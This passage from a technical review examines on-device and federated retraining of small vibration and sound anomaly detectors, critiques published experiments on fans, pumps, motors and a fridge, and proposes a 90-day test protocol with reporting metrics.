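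These figures count only the models sent to the device. The device also uploads at least 15 of every 64 images after the initial rounds. If the fan sensor followed the same rule with its spectra, the uploads would take at least 3.9 joules per batch, compared with 1.3 joules to train locally on all 64. The rule could use even more energy just after the ventilation fan starts, because an outdated model may give every reading a high anomaly score, and the sensor would then upload everything. The paper describes a related feedback loop, in which a missed shift leaves the device with a poor model, which then selects poor data for the next update.

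OCLADS also assumes that the server receives a correct label for each uploaded image in time for training, and that the radio link is error-free. For a fan, the label would have to come from an inspection. The experiments therefore show how few model transfers a device needs when someone supplies the labels, but in a factory, supplying the labels is harder than limiting the transfers.

### Sharing parameters instead of readings

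In federated learning, several devices train on their own data and share only model parameters. *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks* describes the usual procedure. A server sends the same model to all devices, each device trains it locally and returns the new parameters, and the server combines them, often by averaging. The cycle repeats until the combined model is good enough. Federated learning helps when each device has too little data to train a model alone, but every device still needs enough memory for training.

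It can also take a lot of airtime. *Federated Learning and LLM-Driven Threat Intelligence for Zero Trust IoT Architecture* (2026) trained an autoencoder on network traffic this way over ten rounds. Each round averaged 2,409 KB of communication and 115 seconds of local training. At the fan sensor's bit rate, each round's data would take about an hour to send.

*An On-Device Federated Learning Approach for Cooperative Model Update between Edge Devices* shows that OS-ELM autoencoders can combine their training in a single exchange. The arithmetic is the same as for combining an old and a new speed on one device, except that the two sets of weights come from different devices with the same random input weights. Each device computes the tables U = K and V = Kβ. A device that receives another's tables adds them to its own and calculates the merged weights, (U₁ + U₂)⁻¹(V₁ + V₂).

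In the small network from the earlier worked example, merging the models of two devices gives the same weights as training one device on all three readings. Suppose one device has trained on the quiet-room readings (1, 1) and (2, 2), so K = 5 and β = (1, 1). Another has trained only on the noisy reading (1, 3), whose hidden value is 2, so K = 4 and β = (0.5, 1.5). The sums are U = 9 and V = (7, 11), which give β = (0.78, 1.22), as the single device found. Averaging the weights would have given (0.75, 1.25), because it ignores how much data each model was trained on.

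Sending the fan autoencoder's 36 KiB of tables takes about 9 joules and 54 seconds of airtime, which is less than uploading the spectra would take if there are more than 36 of them. The federated backpropagation network in the comparison needed 50 rounds. If a fan autoencoder trained by backpropagation also needed 50, the uploads alone would take 81 minutes and about 850 joules.

Merging requires a matrix inversion, which the reading-by-reading update avoids. With 32 hidden nodes, the inversion takes roughly 33,000 multiplications, and multiplying the result by V takes another 262,000. Together, these steps take about as much arithmetic as ten training updates, which a microcontroller can manage. The published timings come from a desktop computer, where a merge with 64 hidden nodes took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with about 98 milliseconds for 50 rounds of the ordinary method.

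The accuracy test used motion data from smartphones. Two devices each learned a different activity, such as walking or lying down, and the test then treated both activities as normal and all others as anomalies. Before merging, the average AUC was 0.76, which is unsurprising because each device had trained on only one of the two activities. After merging, the average was very similar to those of autoencoders trained on both activities by backpropagation. One of these autoencoders reached 0.87. On handwritten digits, the backpropagation models did slightly better than the merged models.

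In another of the experiments, one device learned normal driving and the other learned aggressive driving. After the merge, the first device reconstructed aggressive driving with a low error, so it would no longer report that driving as an anomaly. This was the intended result, but a sensor that had learned a cracked blade as normal would pass that on in the same way to every sensor that merged with it.

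If a sensor turns out to have been on a damaged machine, a server that has kept each sensor's U and V can subtract that sensor's contribution, because merging is addition. Without forgetting, the result is the model that the other sensors would have produced alone. With a forgetting factor, the server would also have to track how much weight the old contribution still had.

### Privacy

Readings kept on the device can still leak. Suppose a sensor uploads U and V before and after training on a single reading x. U grows by hᵀh and V by hᵀx, where h is the row of hidden values. The diagonal of hᵀh contains the squares of the hidden values. The sigmoid function used in the fan sensor makes every hidden value positive, so the server can recover h by taking square roots. Dividing a row of hᵀx by the matching hidden value then gives x exactly. Uploading only after many readings makes this much harder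 because the sums mix the readings together.

A factory may not mind sending a fan's vibration spectra to its server, although they reveal when the machine runs and how fast. Medical data need stronger protection. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Autoencoder for ECG Anomaly Detection on Edge Devices* (2026) divided heart recordings unevenly among ten clients and found that federated training matched central training for three kinds of autoencoder. It then added random noise to the gradients to give a formal privacy guarantee. Detection got worse as the noise increased, and once the AUC fell below about 0.61, the noise overwhelmed what the autoencoder was learning.

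### Copying a trained model

If several machines are nearly identical, one device can train and the others can copy its model. Albaiz and Amsaad did this with their fridge monitor. The first microcontroller wrote its three cluster centres, the mean and standard deviation of each of the five features, and the alarm threshold to a text file on a memory card. A second microcontroller read the file and began monitoring without the minute of training the first had needed.

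The second device detected exactly the same anomalies as the first and processed 43,285 records in 58.51 seconds, compared with 58.52 for the first. But both devices used data from the same fridge, and the same model should give the same answers on the same data. The test therefore shows that the file format works, but not whether the model suits another fridge. A second fridge with an older compressor might always draw more current and trigger the copied threshold even when healthy.

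The model's 26 numbers take up 104 bytes in binary form, which the fan sensor's radio could send in 0.15 seconds. Copying is therefore the least resource-intensive way to share a model. The receiving device could adjust the means and standard deviations to its own machine after an inspection. The second microcontroller checks that the file contains the right number of values within plausible ranges, and keeps its existing configuration if the file is damaged. Albaiz and Amsaad leave protection against deliberate tampering to future work.

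### Training on the charger

A device that regularly returns to a charger can split its training by time of day. In *Hypnos*, Guedes, Apolinario and Frenkel (2026) describe a chip design that learns lightly on battery power and does the heavier training while charging. They built a prototype on a programmable logic board and estimated the area and power of a manufactured chip from the design.

During the day, a frozen image network turns each picture into a list of features. For each class, the device keeps a prototype, which is the running average of that class's feature lists. It updates the prototype with each new labelled picture without needing gradients, much as the centroid method updates its recent centroid. The device also stores each picture in compressed form for later. It takes features from an intermediate layer, splits them into short pieces, and replaces each piece with the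 number of the closest entry in a fixed codebook. This shrinks a picture's features from 31.3 kB to 784 bytes, and the device has room for about 160 such records between charges.

When the device is on the charger, it transfers these records. The charger adds them to a buffer of up to 7,000, decodes a mixture of old and new ones, and retrains the last part of the network by backpropagation. It then writes the new parameters back to the device, which does not have to store the 5.5 MB buffer or run the backward pass.

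Guedes and colleagues compare Hypnos with an earlier system that also stores intermediate features but trains on the device itself. The test used short videos of 50 objects, which arrived one object at a time.

| System | Accuracy | Time on the device per picture | Memory on the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypnos, 8-bit activations | 78.6% | 7.8 s | 4.35 MB |
| Hypnos, 16-bit activations | 81.6% | 10.5 s | 4.71 MB |
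| Earlier system, accurate setting | 75.2% | 8.4 s | 107.4 MB |
| Earlier system, fast setting | 67.2% | 0.07 s | 6.04 MB |

The times for Hypnos don't include the charger's delay, which adds about 1.5 seconds per picture. Hypnos also uses a newer image network than the earlier system, which may explain some of its higher accuracy. But when the researchers ran both training methods in software on the same network, the day-and-night method was at least as accurate as the other wherever they divided the network.

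The 8-bit design would draw 33 milliwatts and use 0.26 joules per picture, about as much energy as the fan sensor uses to transmit one spectrum. Its memory is about 16 times that of the Pico, mostly because the frozen image network takes up 3.7 MB. A vibration model would need far less memory. Hypnos also learns from labelled pictures, whereas an anomaly detector would have to determine without labels whether a reading belongs in the prototype for normal.

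Splitting the work this way suits wearables, handheld meters and robots, which return to a charger anyway. A sensor on a fan, however, may run for years on one set of batteries. A technician's laptop, connected by cable during an inspection, could take the charger's place. The cable would avoid the slow radio, and the laptop could test the new model on stored faults while the technician confirms that the fan is healthy.

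## Testing whether local retraining keeps a detector accurate

Wherever it is trained, a new model is useful only if healthy readings stay below the alarm threshold and faulty ones still rise above it. The most direct test of this on a small vibration sensor is the cooling-fan experiment. Matsutani, Tsukada and Kondo first described it in *On-Device Learning* (2022), and Sunaga, Kondo and Matsutani published a revised version in 2023.

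### The cooling-fan experiment

The researchers recorded the vibration of a healthy 12 cm fan, a fan with holes in a blade and a fan with a chipped blade. They made recordings at 2,500, 2,000 and 1,500 revolutions per minute (rpm) and at standstill, both in an office room and near a ventilation fan.

They then compared a frozen detector, trained only on office recordings, with one retrained on healthy recordings made near the ventilation fan. Both scored further recordings from near the fan in seven tasks.

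| Task | Normal | Anomaly | Training spectra | Test spectra | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 rpm | Healthy fan at this speed | Other speeds, standstill | 300 | 235 | Frozen detector did not recognise 2,500 rpm as normal; retrained one did |
| 2,000 rpm | Healthy fan at this speed | Other speeds, standstill | 300 | 235 | Shown only in a chart |
| 1,500 rpm | Healthy fan at this speed | Other speeds, standstill | 300 | 235 | Shown only in a chart |
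| Standstill | Stationary fan | All three speeds | 300 | 235 | Easy for both |
| Holes in a blade | Healthy fan | Damaged fan | 1,200 | 470 | Retrained detector better |
| Chipped blade | Healthy fan | Damaged fan | 1,200 | 470 | Retrained detector better |
| Four speeds | – | – (identify the speed) | 1,200 | 470 | Retrained detector better |

The counts are for a single test, and the researchers repeated each test with different spectra. They measured AUC in the first six tasks and the share of correctly identified speeds in the last one. The paper shows these results only in a bar chart without values, so there is no exact figure for how much retraining helped.

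In the score plot for the 2,500 rpm task, the first 60 or so test spectra come from a fan at normal speed and the rest from other speeds. Only the retrained detector's scores separate the two groups. In the plot for the task with holes in a blade, the damaged fan replaces the healthy one after 235 spectra. The retrained detector's score then stays high, while the frozen detector makes mistakes.

All the test readings came from the noisy location, so a uniform rise in the scores would have left the AUC unchanged. The better AUC after retraining therefore reflects a better ranking of damaged fans above healthy ones, which a new alarm threshold alone could not have achieved. (A detector with several autoencoders has several score scales, however, and adjusting each one separately might have recovered part of the difference.)

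In the two damage tasks, the detector adapted to the ventilation fan and still gave damaged fans higher scores, which the drift-detector experiments did not test.

### Local data or local computation

Only the retrained detector was trained on readings from the noisy location. That is enough to explain the result, and it does not depend on where the training took place. OS-ELM computes an exact least-squares solution, so a server with the same readings and the same random input weights would have computed the same output weights, apart from rounding. With those weights, the sensor would have had the same AUC.

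Matsutani and colleagues did not test a network retrained on a server. They refer to the ONLAD tests for a comparison with backpropagation, but those tests used public datasets instead of fans. A server could have trained a deeper network on the noisy readings, or a single network on readings from both locations. Engineers could also have recorded the fan beside several sources of noise before installation, which might have made a frozen detector good enough. The experiment therefore supports collecting data where the machine runs, but the case for training on the sensor itself depends on energy, delay and whether a connection is available.

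The accuracy figures also come from a larger model than the one on the sensor. The test model in the revised paper is about four times the size of the 176 KiB version that runs on the Raspberry Pi Pico, and too large for the Pico's 264 KiB of memory. The smaller version has half as many hidden nodes and one spectrum value every 2 hertz instead of every hertz. The coarser spectrum should still distinguish the speeds, because their rotation peaks are about 8 hertz apart. But it may merge a peak from the ventilation fan with one that indicates damage if the two are within a hertz or two of each other.

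Only two of the seven tasks involve damage. In the other anomaly-detection tasks, the "anomaly" is usually a healthy fan running at another speed, and a factory that uses all three speeds would not want the detector to report it. The evidence on faults therefore comes from two kinds of blade damage, both of which unbalance the fan. A worn bearing might behave differently in the same noise.

The experiment was also short. At the sensor's rate of one spectrum a second, the 300 training spectra cover five minutes and the 470 test spectra cover less than eight. The public version of the dataset has just over 11,000 spectra, about three hours of vibration. The surroundings changed once, with no return to the office, and the researchers knew that the fan was healthy when they collected the training data. They reported AUC, which doesn't give the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold.

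### Trials on pumps, motors and a fridge

Other groups have run detectors that learn on a microcontroller, either for longer periods or on other machines. *An Adaptable and Unsupervised TinyML Anomaly Detection System for Extreme Industrial Environments* (Antonini, Pincheira and colleagues, 2023) describes a sensor designed for submersible wastewater pumps. *On-Device Training Based Anomaly Detection Platform* (Thai, Tran and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that monitored the sound of a three-phase motor with two ESP32 microcontrollers, one to record and one to learn. The table compares these trials with the fridge monitor of Albaiz and Amsaad and the sound detector of Zewail and colleagues.

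| Trial | Test duration | Faults | Did normal conditions change? | Frozen comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonini and colleagues, pump sensor | Short bench runs with a computer fan | Disturbances of the test bench; no accuracy reported | No | No |
| Thai and colleagues, motor | 1,000 one-second windows in each state | 3 | Not deliberately | No |
| Albaiz and Amsaad, fridge | 14 days | 1 thermostat change, 2 door openings, power interruptions | No; the new thermostat setting counted as a fault | No |
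| Zewail and colleagues, replayed machine sounds | 182 ten-second recordings | 91 faulty recordings from 5 types of machine | No | No |

The pump is a good place for local training because nobody can reach the sensor once it is under water, and the sensor can send only 2,400 bits per second through the pump's power cable. The motion sensor in it produces about 108,000 bits per second if each value takes 16 bits.

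The detector is an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that split the data at random until each reading is separated from the others. Unusual readings tend to need fewer splits, which gives them a higher anomaly score. The sensor summarises each half-second of vibration in ten numbers and trains the forest on 100 of these summaries. Training takes 1.2 to 6.4 seconds, depending on the number of trees.

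The detector is therefore trained on only 50 seconds of normal operation. If the pump later moves thicker water, the sensor may report a fault until an operator orders retraining. The 100 summaries take up about 4 kB. The power cable could carry that in well under a minute, so a gateway could have trained the same model for comparison.

Antonini and colleagues measured training time and memory use with an 80 mm computer fan on a plate suspended over springs. They call detection accuracy "beyond the scope of this work" and leave a run of several months to future work. The paper is inconsistent about whether the device had already been installed in a pump, but it reports no detection results from a pump.

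In the motor trial, Thai and colleagues trained six versions of a small autoencoder beside the running motor, for between 7 and 79 minutes. They then introduced a lost phase, a shifted phase and a failed bearing. Two versions classified all 4,000 test windows correctly, and the other four were between 98.87 and 99.62 per cent accurate.

These accuracy figures make false alarms look rarer than they would be in use, because three quarters of the test windows contained a fault, whereas a working motor is healthy almost all the time. One version with 99.6 per cent accuracy flagged 16 of the 1,000 normal windows as faulty. At one decision a second, that rate would produce about 1,400 false alarms a day.

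A detector that raises no false alarms in 1,000 test windows may still raise many in use. If none occurs in n independent windows, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the true false-alarm rate is about 3/n. For 1,000 windows, the limit is 0.3 per cent, or about 260 false alarms a day. The real limit is probably higher, because neighbouring windows of motor sound are not independent.

The trial may also contain unplanned drift. Thai and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to the normal scores and set the threshold so that at most one normal window in 10,000 should exceed it. Four of the six versions instead flagged between 150 and 370 in 10,000. Either the fitted curve described the highest normal scores badly or the sound changed after calibration. The researchers suggest that surrounding noise may explain why a version trained for 79 minutes did worse than one trained for 30. They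 leave concept drift to future work.

The fridge trial lasted longest, with a reading every 30 seconds for 14 days, but its perfect result is based on few events. A fixed rule detected the power interruptions by checking whether the compressor had been off for about an hour, so the learned model had only three events to detect: five hours of extra cooling after the thermostat change and two door openings of about 15 minutes each. A detector that catches only 37 per cent of such events would still catch all three about one time in 20.

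A detector that raises no false alarms in two weeks could still have a true rate of about one every five days. Albaiz and Amsaad call their result a proof of concept. They tested their later clustering detector on a single appliance over fourteen days, so it does not broaden the evidence much.

The sound detector has a weakness that short tests cannot reveal. It stores its learned centre only in working memory, so after each restart the board must compute a new one from 30 seconds of sound. If the power fails after a bearing has begun to wear, the detector will learn the worn bearing as normal when it restarts, even with continual updating switched off.

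### What longer studies add

*A Low-Cost IoT Device for Environmental Monitoring and Embedded Solar Forecasting*, a month-long study from 2026, shows why a trial needs a frozen model for comparison. A small device in Zapopan, Mexico, updated its forecasting network every day. Its average daytime error fell from 0.347 volts in the first week to 0.227 volts in the fourth, a drop of about 35 per cent.

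The researchers then ran the same month of inputs through the model with and without the daily updates, from five starting points. The updating model had the lower error every time, but only by 0.025 volts on average. Most of the drop in error occurred because the weather in May became more like the weather in the training data. Similarly, a sensor on a ventilation fan may stop giving false alarms because someone has switched off the fan, whether or not the sensor has retrained.

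The forecaster is also easier to check than an anomaly detector, because its predictions can be compared with the actual values as soon as the forecast period has passed. With a fan sensor, an inspection may be months away, and until then the device has no correct answers to show whether an update was an improvement.

Longer studies can also cover periods when old conditions return. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling*, also from 2026, examines a classifier that recognises household and office devices by their network traffic. Without retraining, the classifier became less accurate as the devices' behaviour changed, then partly recovered in late 2023. The researchers traced one such recovery to a device whose behaviour had moved back towards the training data. A trial that stopped before the recovery would have overstated the need for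 retraining and missed any harm from forgetting the old behaviour.

*On-Device Continual Learning for Unsupervised Visual Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Manufacturing* (2025) reports a 12 per cent improvement in AUC for a visual inspection system, compared with another method of choosing which normal examples to store. This comparison does not measure how much retraining improves on a frozen detector. The system runs on a Jetson Nano, a small computer, and training needs up to 25 MB of memory, roughly 90 times as much as the Pico has.

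### The survey's evidence, and what it leaves out

Pavan and colleagues' survey of about 70 works suggests that long trials are generally lacking. The anomaly-detection applications it covers, which include industrial measurements, a fan, drivers' behaviour and heart signals, all adapt to a single change at installation.

Sensor calibration is the only real application in the survey that deals with repeated drift. One of the two calibration studies corrects motion sensors as their temperature changes, and the other corrects pressure sensors using occasional reference measurements. A reference measurement shows the sensor's error directly, but no comparable instrument can show whether a spectrum unfamiliar to a vibration detector means damage.

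None of the surveyed works on repeated drift reports energy use, according to Pavan and colleagues. This is a serious omission because a device that keeps learning uses more energy with every update. When works on other kinds of change report energy use, some give it per reading and others per batch, per pass through the data or for a complete training run. A figure per reading can be thousands of times smaller than one for a complete run, even when the two methods are equally efficient.

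The survey cites none of the papers by Matsutani, Tsukada, Sunaga and Yamada, the Keio University group behind ONLAD, the fan sensor and the centroid method. But the fan sensor appears to meet the survey's criteria, since it learns on a microcontroller with 264 KiB of memory.

Including these papers would weaken the claim that sensor calibration is the only application under repeated drift. In the centroid-method tests, fan vibration changes after the detector starts running, and one stream later returns to the original condition. However, the researchers built these short streams from recordings, so the papers would add examples of anomaly detection under drift but not a long deployment.

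### A test with four detectors

A fairer test could use the same cooling fans and give four detectors the same starting model and the same readings.

| Detector | What it can change after installation | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | The loss caused by drift |
| Threshold-only | The alarm threshold, using recent scores | The benefit of recalibration over the frozen detector |
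| Locally retrained | The model and threshold, on the sensor | The benefit of a new model over a new threshold |
| Server-retrained | The model and threshold, after an upload and a download | The effect of moving the training off the sensor |

The test should include two versions of server retraining. In one, the server trains the same small network on the same readings, so any difference from local training comes from delay or lost messages. In the other, the server can use a larger network and stored examples of faults, which shows how much its extra resources help. The rules for uploading could follow *Online Continual Learning for Anomaly Detection in IoT under Data Distribution Shifts*, in which the device selects samples and the server decides when to send a new model.

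Every detector should process each reading in the same order:

1. It computes the anomaly score with its current model and decides whether to raise the alarm.
2. The test computer records the score, the decision and the true state of the fan.
3. The detector decides whether to train on the reading, without access to the true state.

Testing a detector on each reading before training on it is called prequential evaluation. Pavan and colleagues describe it as the usual method for data that keep changing. It prevents a detector from scoring well by recognising readings it has already learned. It also shows when training on early signs of a fault makes the detector miss later ones.

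The test must also give every detector the same inspection results. If a technician confirms that the fan is healthy before local retraining, the server and the threshold-only detector should receive that confirmation too. Otherwise the test compares inspected data with uninspected data. *Unsupervised Multi-Sensor Condition Monitoring of AODD Pump Systems*, a study of air-operated diaphragm pumps, recommends keeping the original healthy model as a reference, collecting new healthy data only after staff have confirmed that the pump is working normally, and then comparing the new data with the old. A separate run without inspections would show how much each detector depends on them.

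### Slow faults and returning conditions

The readings should contain both harmless changes and faults, as in the 90-day schedule below. Without faults, a detector that learns everything would look best, and without harmless changes, the frozen detector would have an unfair advantage.

| Days | What happens to the fan | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | It runs normally in a quiet room | False alarms before any change |
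| 11–30 | Someone switches on a ventilation fan nearby | How quickly the detector recovers |
| 31–50 | A technician adds a little weight to one blade each day | Whether a slow fault raises an alarm |
| 51–60 | The technician removes the weights | Whether the repaired fan now looks abnormal |
| 61–70 | The ventilation fan stops | Whether the detector remembers the quiet room |
| 71–80 | The ventilation fan restarts just as a blade chips | Whether a harmless change hides a fault |
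| 81–90 | The technician fits a healthy blade, then adds the heaviest weight again | Whether the detector has learned the earlier fault as normal |

The technician should add the weights at different rates on different fans, because an adapting detector may miss a fault that grows slowly. The technician should also vary the order of events, cutting the power on some fans while the fault is growing to test whether the detector restarts with its old model or learns to treat the damage as normal.

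A single fan would provide only three faults, but ten would provide 30, and if a detector caught all 30, its true miss rate would probably be below about 10 per cent. Ten fans would also give about 500 days of healthy operation, enough to distinguish a detector that raises one false alarm a week from one that raises one a month, although nearly identical fans in the same building aren't fully independent tests. The schedule is too short to include all the seasons, so some fans should stay in place for a year.

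The researchers should choose all settings, including the forgetting factor, on other fans. They should then set the four thresholds to give the same false-alarm rate in the quiet room. Otherwise, one detector might catch more faults only because its threshold is lower.

If the researchers record the complete stream, they can replay it to all four detectors, as in the solar study. But a replay cannot measure battery use or radio delays, so they also need to run the local version on the sensor, using the 176 KiB model that fits on the Pico. They should check that its scores match those in the replay.

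### What to report

AUC can help explain why a detector failed, but an operator needs results at the threshold the device actually used.

When counting false alarms per day, the researchers should treat a burst of consecutive alarms as one event, because a technician would respond to it once. They also need to report the hours spent in alarm, since a frozen detector that sounds continuously for 20 days beside the ventilation fan would add only one false alarm to the count.

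A fault counts as missed unless a new alarm starts before a deadline, such as the day a blade reaches a dangerous imbalance. An alarm already sounding for another reason, such as a ventilation fan, does not count. Researchers should also report how long each detection took and whether the alarm continued until the repair, since an adapting detector may stop its alarm while the fault is still there.

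**Recovery time** is the time from a harmless change until false alarms return to their original rate and stay there for at least a day. It includes any wait for an inspection, an upload or a new model. Researchers should report cases where the detector never recovers instead of leaving them out of the average. They should also report new and returning conditions separately, because a model that adapts quickly may still have to relearn a familiar condition, such as a quiet room, every time it returns.

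A test should report the sensor's total daily energy use, including measuring, predicting, training, transmitting and receiving. It should also report the energy used by each retraining session, so that others can estimate the total for a machine that changes more or less often. Local training uses less energy than uploading the spectra, but the daily total would show whether the difference matters once the energy the sensor uses while asleep is included.
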